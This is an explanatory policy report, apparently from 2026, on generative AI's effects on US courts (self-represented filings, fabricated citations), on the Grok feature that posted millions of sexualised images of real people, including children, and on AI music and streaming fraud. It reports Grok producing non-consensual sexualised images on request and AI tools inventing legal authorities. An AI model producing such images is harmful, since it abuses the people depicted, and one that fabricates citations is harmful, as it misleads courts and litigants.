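| Plaintiff without a lawyer | 4,152 | 6,423 | +54.7% |
| Plaintiff with a lawyer | 31,654 | 30,637 | −3.2% |
| All cases, including some in neither group | 36,697 | 37,765 | +2.9% |

The total number of federal lawsuits barely rose, but the share filed by people without lawyers rose from 11.3% to 16.9%, and reached 22.3% in the last quarter studied. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found almost the same increase in a larger set of 4.5 million cases.

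The share had been growing by less than 0.1 percentage points a year and then began to grow by 3.0 points a year, which fits a technology that spread gradually. The types of case also fit AI use. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare* reports that Shah and Levy found increases in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where much of the drafting is formulaic, and none in patent or securities law. The rise appeared in 44 of the 50 states, which makes a local cause unlikely.

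Neither pattern proves that AI caused the increase, and visible AI drafting is too rare to account for all of it. Cohen-Sasson scored complaints for features typical of AI text, such as sentences of similar length and certain words that AI uses often. In the two case categories he examined, about 14% of complaints written without a court form showed these features beyond the level expected from complaints that predate ChatGPT. But the increase makes up 35% of recent self-represented filings. The rest of the increase may come from plaintiffs who used AI in ways that don't show in the text, such as to learn how to sue, or who had other reasons for suing.

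Each case also seems to involve more paperwork. According to The Decoder, self-represented cases generated 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* gives an average of 23,000 such cases a year for 2005 to 2022. There were 41,490 in fiscal year 2025, an increase of about 80%. Together, these increases imply roughly 40% more entries per case. Entries per case also rose 23% in cases with lawyers.

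Cohen-Sasson then compared the complaints that looked AI-written with others from the same period.

| Self-represented complaints since ChatGPT, without a court form | Looks AI-written | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first appearance in the sample | 79% | 70% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 48% | 39% |
| Dismissed | 61% | 54% |
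| Plaintiff won, where the court gave judgment for one side | 3 of 47 | 28 of 333 |

The outcome rows cover only cases that have ended. AI-written complaints look more professional but do worse, perhaps because AI lets people file claims that were too weak to be worth drafting by hand. Some cases end early enough that the defendant doesn't have to answer. There are too few wins to show whether AI helps or hurts.

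### Delay

Shah and Levy found that the length of cases has hardly changed so far, and Futurism's *MIT Expert Warns Courts "Will Basically Have to Grind to a Halt"* reports the same. But the longest cases filed in 2025 are still open, so the effect on them is not yet known. Even if the average length stays the same, 80% more self-represented cases would eventually leave judges with 80% more of them open at once.

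Judges' impressions of AI-written filings vary. In Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*, a Washington state judge named Wilson says a person without a lawyer used to file one or two motions but can now "file 10 motions in 20 minutes". In New Jersey, Chief Judge Renée Marie Bumb reports that self-represented filings rose more than 80% between 2024 and the first 11 months of 2026, while the number of judges and staff stayed the same. Such filings have doubled in the District of Columbia since 2019, but Chief Judge James Boasberg hasn't noticed a significant increase on his docket. He finds the AI-assisted filings more coherent but sometimes longer and more convoluted. Lawyers have told Futurism that answering many AI-written motions raised some clients' bills from a few thousand dollars to tens of thousands.

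Most US lawsuits are in state courts, where there is less data. Stanford researchers estimated that AI helped write 38% of this year's civil complaints in Santa Clara County and 36% in San Francisco, excluding debt collection, according to La Gaceta's *El 38% de las demandas civiles se escribe con IA*. Among people without lawyers in Santa Clara, the share rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026. These figures measure AI use, not added volume or delay. They are also uncertain, because a single detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings. The researchers estimated the share by comparing recent complaints with those from before ChatGPT, which did not let them identify the individual complaints written with AI.

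### Certificates and fines

Without a reliable detector, courts must rely on what filers tell them. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed requiring all filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked the output, according to eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026). It later decided against the rule. According to Dechert's *Scrutiny Of AI At The Bar* (2026), California, by contrast, will require lawyers to disclose any use of generative AI in court filings and take "reasonable steps" to verify the output from 1 January 2027, but the law doesn't define those steps.

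Nobody appears to have measured whether certificates reduce errors. A court knows who signed a document and can punish a false statement, so it has more leverage than curl, whose reporters soon stopped admitting to AI use. But lawyers already vouch for what they sign, so a certificate is mainly a reminder. Courts that assign cases at random could test whether the reminder works by comparing judges who require a certificate with judges in the same courthouse who don't.

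Penalties have grown, and the largest involving a US lawyer is about $110,000, in a case with orders from December 2025 and March 2026. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Most penalties are much lighter. Vaquill AI found a dollar amount in 158 of the 587 entries for US lawyers, and the median of those amounts was $3,000. It found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587.

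Heavier penalties did not immediately stop the problem. The database has 207 US cases involving lawyers from 2025 and 361 from roughly the first nine months of 2026, so the monthly average rose from about 17 to 39. This is consistent with the worldwide decline during 2026, because much of the earlier growth came late in 2025. Fines may have contributed to the decline, but so may better AI tools or judges tiring of writing about fakes. If lawyers' use of AI also rose, the error rate per AI-assisted filing may have fallen even as cases increased.

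A $3,000 fine may be too small to change behaviour by itself. If checking the citations takes an hour that a lawyer could bill at $300, the expected fine exceeds the saving only if skipping the check carries more than a 10% chance of a fine. Suspension and public embarrassment make the penalty much heavier for a lawyer. They matter less to someone who will never file another case and may not have heard of the earlier fines. In Canada, where 83% of the decisions concern people without lawyers, 77% ended in a warning or no recorded sanction.

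Courts have also reduced penalties for people who admit the error promptly. The Ninth Circuit wrote that it might have been more lenient if the lawyers had disclosed their AI use and apologised when they corrected their filing. Such leniency makes sense even if it weakens deterrence a little, because an early admission spares the opponent and the judge much of the work of finding the error.

### Fees, length limits and orders against repeat litigants

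The surge happened despite the $405 cost of starting a federal lawsuit, and most of the growth came from people who paid it. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Applying those rates to the quarterly averages above gives an estimated increase of about 72% in paying plaintiffs and about 31% in those with waivers. This doesn't mean fees have no effect, since the fee also existed before ChatGPT and may have kept out many others.

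The fee also doesn't limit filings within a case, because a plaintiff pays once to open the case and can then file repeated motions for free, as Sauve did with his 50 extra documents. Charging for motions beyond a certain number would target the added paperwork more directly, though it would also penalise people whose cases need that many.

Page limits have a similar gap, because a litigant can split a long argument into several motions. They limit how much a judge must read in each motion, but there seems to be no study of whether they have reduced the workload from AI-written filings.

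Court forms may work better. The Stanford researchers found almost no sign of AI in debt cases, where plaintiffs use forms, and in Cohen-Sasson's data the increase in AI-like writing was 4.3% of form complaints and 13.9% of other complaints. This is weak evidence, since AI is harder to detect in a form and people who choose forms may differ from those who don't. Still, courts can use forms to ask for the two or three pages Wilson says she needs on who the person is, what they want and why. When she gets a long brief full of inapplicable law, she is sometimes unsure what the person is asking for.

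Courts can also require a person who repeatedly brings meritless cases to get permission before filing again. The judge in Sauve's case ordered staff to shred any further filings from him. California has added more than twice as many people to its list of vexatious litigants so far this year as in 2022, and Texas nearly three times as many. Florida's additions rose tenfold, partly because the state widened its definition. Courts are using the measure more, but these figures don't show whether it has reduced their total load. It can stop a repeat filer, but about four fifths of the AI-written complaints in Cohen-Sasson's sample came from plaintiffs who had not appeared there before.

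### Who would lose access

The strongest reason to be careful with all these measures is that many people with good claims cannot afford a lawyer, and in the United States there is no general right to one in civil cases. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) gives the example of a homeowner who paid a contractor $25,000 for bathroom work he never did. A chatbot wrote her a decent petition that needed only minor changes. AI can also help defendants. Stanford Law School's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* notes that many people facing eviction or debt collection never respond and lose by default.

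The rise in lawsuits may therefore be partly good news. In Vermont's federal court, self-represented cases rose from about 45 a year to over 1,100 in fiscal year 2024. Almost all the growth came from immigrants asking the court to order a government agency to decide their stalled applications. Online guides recommended drafting the petition with Microsoft's Copilot and paying a lawyer $150 to review it. These lawsuits can succeed without a judgment if the agency decides the application after being sued, so the low win rates in the federal data may understate what people gain by suing.

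Levy, one of the two researchers, told MLex that self-represented people still very rarely win, which leaves it unclear whether access to justice has improved. Cohen-Sasson points out that more people may win even if the success rate stays the same, because more people file. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, warns that greater access may reduce the courts' ability to deliver justice. If judges have less time per case, people with good claims are worse off too, including those who would have sued without AI.

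A higher filing fee would keep out some poor people without reducing the number of extra motions. Verification rules also burden people without training the most. Judges who adopt New York's model rule give self-represented people the same duty to review AI output as lawyers. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds no research on whether self-represented people can judge the quality of AI legal writing. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher quoted by Willison (2025), calls it a scandal that cheap AI tools have let down so many people who depend on them.

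### Checking citations at filing

An automatic check would put less of this burden on the filer. When someone uploads a document, software could look up each citation and list those it can't find. The filer could then correct them before anyone else reads the document. The tools already exist in some form. *From Process to Evidence* describes citation checking as a defined task that software supports adequately, and Charlotin has built a reference checker himself. But no court appears to have published results from testing such a check at the filing stage.

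A citation check should probably warn filers instead of rejecting documents. If the software failed to find 1% of real citations, because of typing errors or unpublished decisions, a document with 30 real citations would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. A filer can deal with that in a few minutes, but if every alarm went to a clerk, the court would have a new queue, like arXiv's queue of flagged papers. A court could test this by showing the warning to a random half of filers and comparing how many fake citations remain in each group's filings.

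Such checks would catch only the simplest errors. Lee, in *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, expects them to help with obvious fabrications, but an authority must also support the claim it is cited for. In May 2026 a Louisiana judge found seven quotations in one brief that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. More advanced software might catch those too. It would have more trouble with a document Wilson received that described the law accurately but had nothing to do with the case. Daniel Ho, one of the Stanford researchers, worries less about fake citations, which people can at least detect, than about unreliable arguments that contain no invented cases.

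Courts are also testing AI for their own use. The Los Angeles County Superior Court is trying an AI clerk on motions that judges have already decided, and a spokesperson said the court was months if not years from using it, according to Route Fifty's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026). Testing on decided motions lets the court compare the software's work with known rulings without putting anyone's case at risk, but it would not show whether judges short of time would check a draft carefully.

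A case in Mississippi gives reason to doubt that human-paced oversight can keep up with automated content generation. A federal judge issued an order that cited a nonexistent decision and attributed statements to fictitious people, after a law clerk had used generative AI. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Fifth Circuit cancelled a later order in the case and reassigned the case to another judge. The opposing party and an appeals court had to do the checking.

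## Sexualised images from Grok and the speed of the law

A court can catch a fake citation before a judge relies on it, but a sexualised picture of a real person does harm as soon as others see it. On 29 December 2025 the social network X added a feature for altering photos of real people with Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X. Users could ask Grok's public account to undress someone in a photo, and Grok posted the result publicly on X.

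Interest rose sharply two days later, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that. In the next nine, it posted more than 4.4 million, 14 times as many (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*).

### Three million images in eleven days

The best-known estimate of how many of Grok's images were sexualised comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, which scales up to 3,002,712, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports. Over those 11 days, that averages about 190 sexualised images a minute.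 The sample also included 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to 23,338, or an average of one every 41 seconds.

With a sample this large, chance could shift the total by only about 1% either way. The estimate for children is less certain because it is based on 101 images, and chance alone could put it anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

The CCDH counted as sexualised any picture of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. It did not examine the users' prompts, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, so its estimate doesn't show how many pictures were of real people who had not agreed. The estimate also leaves out everything that people made privately in Grok's app and on its website.

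Conger and colleagues used a narrower definition. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and the other to judge whether an image was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million in nine days. The number depends on the definition, but both estimates are in the millions. By comparison, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

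Human moderators could not realistically have checked these images before Grok posted them. At 30 seconds per image, checking 4.6 million images in 11 days would have required 145 people working at all times, or about 600 full-time staff. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025 (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

Software could have stopped many of the requests, though. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a research group, collected 1,625 requests for abusive images from one hour on 7 January. Its report, *Grok’d*, says that more than half used similar or repeated wording. A filter for those phrases would have cost almost nothing per request and worked at least until users changed their wording. CIR adds that abuse of ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana, which have such safeguards, has been far less visible.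 This is weak evidence for filters, because those tools don't post their pictures on a social network, where outsiders can count them.

### Eleven months without a ruling

The table counts days from the feature's launch. Most of the dates for Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, come from Mann (2026), *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, and Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of regulation.

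| Date | What happened | Days since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | X launches the photo-editing feature | 0 |
| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom asks X to explain itself by 9 January | 7 |
| 8 January | X limits image creation by Grok's X account to paying users | 10 |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | 14 |
| 14 January | X stops Grok's account from putting real people in revealing clothing | 16 |
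| By 27 January | The European Commission opens an investigation | 29 |
| 3 February | Ofcom concludes that xAI itself is outside its powers | 36 |
| 17 February | Ofcom announces that it will test Grok on X with its own accounts | 50 |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its case to illegal content | 289 |
| 2 December | An EU ban on AI tools for making such images takes effect | 338 |

How long the first binding decision took depends on what counts as one. In early January the European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*, but the order did not stop any images. Indonesia and Malaysia went further and banned Grok. CIR mentions both bans in an analysis that discusses the paywall but not the wider block of 14 January, so the bans probably came before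 then, within 16 days of the launch.

Neither Ofcom nor the Commission has decided whether X broke the law. By 2 December, Ofcom's case had been open for 324 days and the Commission's for at least 309. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the regulator had not issued a provisional finding. The Commission opened an earlier case against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million on 5 December 2025 over misleading paid checkmarks, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). At that pace, its decision on Grok would come in early 2028.

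Procedure causes much of the delay. Ofcom has to request information, analyse it and publish a provisional decision, and X then has a right to respond in full before the final decision. These steps protect the accused company, as they do in court, and a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue justifies some care. For the most serious continuing breaches, Ofcom can ask a court for an interim order requiring payment providers and advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it. The block X introduced on 14 January, two days after the case opened, probably made such an order harder to justify.

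X changed Grok long before any ruling. It introduced the paywall the day before Ofcom's deadline, but several governments and much of the public were also pressing X by then, so the timing does not prove that Ofcom caused the change. A side issue gives clearer evidence that an open investigation can change a company's behaviour well before a verdict. During its investigation, Ofcom found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, and X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it.

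### The paywall and the block

The paywall added friction by making users pay. Conger and colleagues write that it significantly reduced the number of images, but their total and the CCDH's both end on 8 January, so neither measures the reduction. The counts from before the paywall are good, but apparently none from after it have been published.

A count of Grok's public posts would overstate the paywall's effect, because users had free alternatives. Non-subscribers could still edit images and undress people after the paywall went up, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). Grok's website also remained free, and CIR found that it required no login, payment card or identity check. A CIR staff member used it to edit a childhood photo of themselves so that they appeared in a bikini. Some users may have moved to the website and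 shared the results elsewhere.

The main objection was that X had begun to sell the ability to abuse people. Paying users could still ask Grok to undress anyone (Futurism, 2026). A patent office's fee for extra claims helps pay for the examiner's time, but X kept the subscription money while the woman in the picture bore the harm. The price would also have stopped mainly casual users, not the most determined ones.

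CIR sees one benefit in the paywall, which is that paying users are easier to identify and punish, and can't easily return after a ban if every new account needs new billing details. That would help most against heavy users, some of whom made a substantial share of the requests CIR collected. Six of the 20 most active accounts had joined in 2025. But traceability deters people only if somebody acts on it, and X also accepts cryptocurrency, which can hide who is paying.

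Under the much broader block of 14 January, Grok's X account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid and wherever they lived. For pictures that Grok generates from scratch, the limit applies only where such images are illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The app and the website still made sexual images in private. Reuters also got sexualised images from Grok in tests after the new limits, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The block seems to have ended the easiest and most public form of the abuse, but nobody outside X can say how much of it moved elsewhere.

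### Removal after a complaint

The main US law on such images, the Take It Down Act of 2025, works mostly after publication. It criminalises publishing intimate images of someone without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove such images within a fixed time after the person shown, or someone acting for them, makes a valid request, and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can take action against platforms that don't comply.

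The Act covers nudity and explicit sexual conduct, so many of Grok's bikini pictures probably fall outside it. British law is broader and also forbids sharing images that show intimate parts of the body through underwear or through wet or transparent clothing. CIR found that such images were the most common kind in its sample.

A removal deadline limits only the time between a complaint and the image's removal. Suppose a woman discovers a picture two days after Grok posts it, takes a day to complain and waits two more days for the platform to act. The picture has been public for five days, and the deadline covered only the last two. If she never finds it, the deadline never starts. While the picture is up, anyone can save it, crop it and post it on another site. The platform that receives her complaint can't remove copies from that site or from people's phones, and a search for identical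 files can miss a cropped version.

Relying on complaints also shifts the work of checking to the victims. If finding and reporting one image takes ten minutes, three million images would take 500,000 hours. Few victims would have time for this, especially if strangers kept making new pictures of them. CIR also came across a method of preventing X from deleting explicit posts, so some of the people making the pictures were working to keep them online.

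A faster deadline would help with some of this but increase the risk that platforms remove lawful pictures. Platforms can face a penalty for leaving an abusive image up, but usually lose very little by mistakenly removing a news photograph or a piece of satire. If a platform receives 10,000 complaints a day and a proper check takes ten minutes, 50 moderators working eight hours each can check 2,400. If the platform removes the other 7,600 pictures unchecked and 5% of the complaints are false, it removes 380 lawful pictures every day.

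AI can write false complaints as easily as false bug reports, so this number could grow quickly. Platforms could reduce the risk by telling the uploader about each complaint and restoring pictures after a successful appeal, although appeals need reviewers too. To judge how well the Act works, the public would need to know how many complaints each platform receives, how many images it removes on time and how many it later restores. The number of complaints alone would be hard to interpret, because it can rise when abuse increases or when more victims learn that they can complain.

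The removal duty also doesn't cover the tools that make the images. Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video* reports that ten "nudifiers", which use AI to undress people in photos, were present on mainstream platforms in the two weeks after the Act passed. Some had begun to turn a single photo into a short explicit video.

### Banning the tools

British and EU law already required X to consider the risks before it launched the feature. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, a platform must update its risk assessment before making significant changes. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large online platforms to submit a report to the Commission before introducing a function that critically affects their risks. The Commission is investigating whether X failed to submit this report for Grok.

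Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk. One called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Regulators rely on companies to report such risks, so a company that leaves a product out may escape scrutiny until something goes wrong. The DSA had a rule for prevention but no step that would have stopped the launch while somebody checked the assessment.

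The DSA also applies only to online platforms and search engines. It covers Grok on X but not separate nudification apps, as Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* explains. Britain's law seems to have a similar gap, since Ofcom can investigate X but not xAI.

The new EU ban, an amendment to the AI Act, applies to the AI systems themselves. Since 2 December 2026, it has prohibited companies from selling or offering AI systems in the EU that are designed to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It also prohibits systems that lack reasonable safeguards against such use, according to *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (Law Society of Ireland, 2026). The safeguard rule matters most for a general chatbot like Grok, because its maker can say that it has many other uses. *EU ban on AI nudification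 apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) mentions safe prompt design and abuse detection as possible safeguards. Breaches can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, says that removing content after the harm is done is not enough, according to Mediafax's *UE interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” cu inteligență artificială* (2026). The January figures support her. A safeguard that blocked nine out of ten sexualised images would have prevented 2.7 million in 11 days without anyone having to complain. It would still have let 300,000 through, so victims would also need a way to get pictures removed.

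Blocking at the source can also stop legitimate images, such as a swimwear advertisement or a medical picture, and few people would notice because the image never appears. But the user can usually rephrase the request or use another tool, so the loss seems smaller than the harm to someone whose picture spreads without consent.

The same amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. These duties include the human-oversight requirements of Article 14. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

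EU lawmakers reached a provisional deal on the ban by 8 May, about four months after the Grok episode. The ban took effect before the Commission had finished its case under the older law. Vergnolle therefore asks whether Europe needed another rule or better enforcement of its existing ones. The ban covers standalone apps that the DSA does not, but it also needs regulators who act quickly.

On the ban's first day, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU, according to research by the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites drew more than six million visits from the EU in October. One day is too short to judge any law, but many countries were also unprepared. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed their AI Act regulators 15 months after the deadline,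 and 11 other countries had made only temporary appointments, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. The Commission is still consulting on guidelines for applying the ban, until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps off their services. Its request could lead to the tools becoming harder to find, but established users may already know where they are. ISD's *Mapping the ’Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 nudification websites and found that 52% of traffic to the top ten came from direct visits, 25% from search engines and less than 4% from social media. Many direct visitors may have first found the sites through a search, so removing the sites from search results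 could reduce traffic by more than a quarter over time.

Payment and hosting companies can do more immediate damage to a site. MrDeepfakes closed in May 2025 after an essential service provider dropped it. But *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) concludes that the wider trade survives such disruptions and notes that cryptocurrency can replace mainstream payment services when they withdraw.

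The AI models behind these apps are harder to withdraw than the apps themselves. The Next Web describes a research group, AI Forensics, auditing image tools on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Hugging Face forbids sexual images made without consent, but only 3% of the audited tools moderated their own output. Someone who downloads a model can also run it on their own computer and remove any built-in filter. When they post an image, the person in it still has to find it and complain.

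## AI-generated music and books in the market

When listeners skip a poor AI-generated song or readers choose another book, the maker of the rejected work earns little or nothing. This market correction works without complaints or a reviewer for every item, but only if payments follow the choices of real people. In music streaming, fake listeners can direct payments to songs that real people didn't choose.

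### How fake listeners take money from musicians

Streaming services generally put royalties into a pool and divide it according to each track's share of plays, so fake plays take money from legitimate artists, as the law firm Venable (2026) explains.

Suppose a service has $1 million to divide among 200 million plays in a month, or half a cent per play. A musician with 100,000 plays gets $500. If a fraudster uses bots to add two million plays, the service divides the same $1 million among 202 million plays. The fraudster collects about $9,900, and the musician gets $495, a $5 loss she is unlikely to notice. Listeners have no reason to object, because none of them has to hear the fraudster's songs.

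One account playing one-minute tracks around the clock would produce 43,200 plays in 30 days, worth about $214, for the price of a subscription. The service could easily spot such an account, so a careful fraudster spreads the plays over many accounts and many songs. Two million plays would look odd on one unknown song but might not if they were spread over 100,000 songs at 20 plays each. AI has made it cheap to produce that many songs. A man from North Carolina pleaded guilty to collecting more than $8 million in royalties by using bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs, according to The Decoder's *The flood of AI music*.

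### What Deezer has counted

The French streaming service Deezer has used its own software since January 2025 to identify tracks made entirely by AI. It has published the results in announcements including *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) and *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

| Month | AI tracks per day | Share of uploads | Share of all streams | Share of AI streams judged fraudulent |
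|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | About 10% | No figure | No figure |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 0.5% | Up to 70% |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | About a third | 0.5% | Up to 70% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 3% | Up to 85% (for 2025) |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% | No newer figure |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% at peak | 1–3% | No newer figure |
| November 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% | 1–3% (October) | No newer figure |

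AI music uploads to Deezer grew ninefold in about a year and a half and then seem to have levelled off. The number in The Straits Times' November article, *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand*, is almost the same as June's, although Deezer may not have updated it.

The AI tracks added to other music uploads rather than replacing them. Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* gives total uploads of about 107,000 a day in September 2025 and 147,000 in November. Subtracting the AI tracks leaves 77,000 in September and 97,000 in November. The same calculation for the other months gives 90,000 to 95,000, with no clear trend.

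People could not check this many tracks by ear. Listening once to 90,000 three-minute tracks would take 4,500 hours, so more than 560 people would have to listen for eight hours every day. Deezer's software instead looks for small traces that AI music generators leave in the sound. People usually can't hear these traces, which rarely occur in real recordings. Each generator leaves its own traces, so the software can also identify which one made a track.

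Deezer says its detection software misses about two AI tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than one human-made track in 10,000. At current volumes, it would miss about 180 AI tracks a day and wrongly flag fewer than nine human-made ones, or at most about 3,300 a year. These error rates are Deezer's own, and the company has sold the software to other companies since January 2026, so it benefits if people think the software is accurate and worry about AI music. The software looks only for tracks made entirely by AI. If uploaders learn to hide the traces of AI generation, Deezer will count their tracks as human-made and undercount AI uploads.

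In 2026, Deezer still quotes its 2025 figure that 85% of streams of AI tracks were fraudulent. Across its whole catalogue, 8% of streams were fraudulent in 2025, according to CelebrityAccess' *Deezer Makes Its AI Detection Tech Available To The Music Industry* (2026). Streams of AI tracks are therefore far more likely to be fraudulent than other streams, but deleting every AI track would still leave most of the fraud. Even if AI tracks had received 3% of all streams in 2025, their fraudulent plays would have been about 2.6% of all streams, or a third of the total fraud.

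### Who filters out the AI tracks

AI tracks are about half of uploads to Deezer, but real people's plays of them make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of streams, assuming 85% of AI-track plays are still fraudulent. The share is similar on Qobuz, another French service. Phonandroid's *Cette plateforme française a osé compter les écoutes de musique IA* reports that AI tracks account for 0.38% of Qobuz's streams and that 60% of those are fraudulent. Real people's plays of AI tracks are therefore about 0.15% of its streams. More than a third of the AI albums on Qobuz have never been played.

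The gap between AI music's share of uploads and its share of streams does not show that the market filters out nearly all AI music, or that only fraud needs attention. Uploads are new tracks, while streams include decades of older music. Most new songs by unknown artists probably get few plays, whether people or AI made them. A fairer test would compare AI tracks with human-made tracks uploaded in the same month by equally unknown artists, but neither service has published that comparison.

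A song on Spotify earns royalties only after 1,000 plays, and tracks that are probably AI-generated are ten times more likely to fall short of that number, according to Mediasat's *Spotify pulls over 50 million AI slop tracks from recommendations* (2026). Taken literally, this means at most a tenth of other tracks fall short. That seems low for a service with so many little-known artists, so Spotify may have meant that AI tracks are a tenth as likely to reach 1,000 plays.

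The platforms also do much of the filtering themselves. Deezer keeps every track it identifies as AI-generated out of its automatic recommendations and editors' playlists, and attributes the low share of listening to this. Qobuz attributes its low share to its human editors. Listeners on both services rarely come across AI music unless they look for it, so the low figures are little evidence of what they would do if they heard it more often.

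Spotify found that the tracks listeners skipped, ignored or said they didn't want to hear were consistently the ones it had identified as "slop or spam" (Engadget's *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem* (2026)). This suggests that listeners reject such tracks when a service recommends them. But Spotify also uses listeners' reactions to decide what counts as slop, so the finding is partly circular.

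Some AI music finds an audience. Engadget reports that Breaking Rust, widely believed to be an AI act, topped a Billboard chart for downloads and has about 700,000 monthly listeners on Spotify. The ten most popular AI artists on Spotify have earned about $2.4 million. Spotify's *Fighting Impersonation, Spam, and Deception* reports that the company paid out $10 billion in 2024. Even if the ten artists earned all their money in one year, it would be only about 0.02% of that total.

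Listeners often can't tell AI-generated music from human-made music. In a survey that Deezer commissioned in November 2025, 97% of 9,000 people failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human-made song. If passing meant classifying all three correctly, random guessing would have produced a 12.5% pass rate. A 3% pass rate would then mean that people misjudged at least one of the songs more often than if they had guessed. Three songs are too few to generalize to all AI music, but the result suggests that many listeners can't avoid it without help.

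Whether this is a market failure depends on whether listeners who enjoy a song also care how it was made. In a second survey, 72% of streaming users said they wanted to know when a service recommends fully AI-generated music, and 74% thought they had none in their playlists (Deezer, 2026). Deezer also checked the libraries of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026 and found at least one such track in 57% of them. These were not the people surveyed, and one track in a large library isn't much, but many people evidently have AI music without knowing it.

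### Labels, recommendations and royalties

Labels could tell listeners that a track is AI-generated when they can't hear it themselves. Deezer has labelled albums containing AI tracks since June 2025. Music Week's *Deezer/Ipsos survey reveals 1 in 2 users now have AI music* (2026) reports that 43% of streaming users say they would skip a fully AI-generated track, though 61% in the same survey said they would listen to one at least once out of curiosity. It is less clear what people do when they see a label. Deezer introduced labels about five months after it began excluding AI tracks from recommendations, so it could compare plays before and after labelling, but it doesn't seem to have published the comparison. It could also test the labels' effect by hiding them from a random group of users for a few weeks.

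Other services rely partly on artists, labels and distributors to disclose the use of AI. Apple Music expects labels and distributors to tag AI content. Spotify lets artists state which parts of a song they made with AI, and it now receives tens of thousands of these statements a day. The statements may be useful for honest musicians, but a fraudster gains nothing by making one. Since September 2026, Spotify has also put an "AI Persona" badge on artists whose identity is AI-generated rather than a real person's. By default, Spotify recommends their music only to listeners who follow them.

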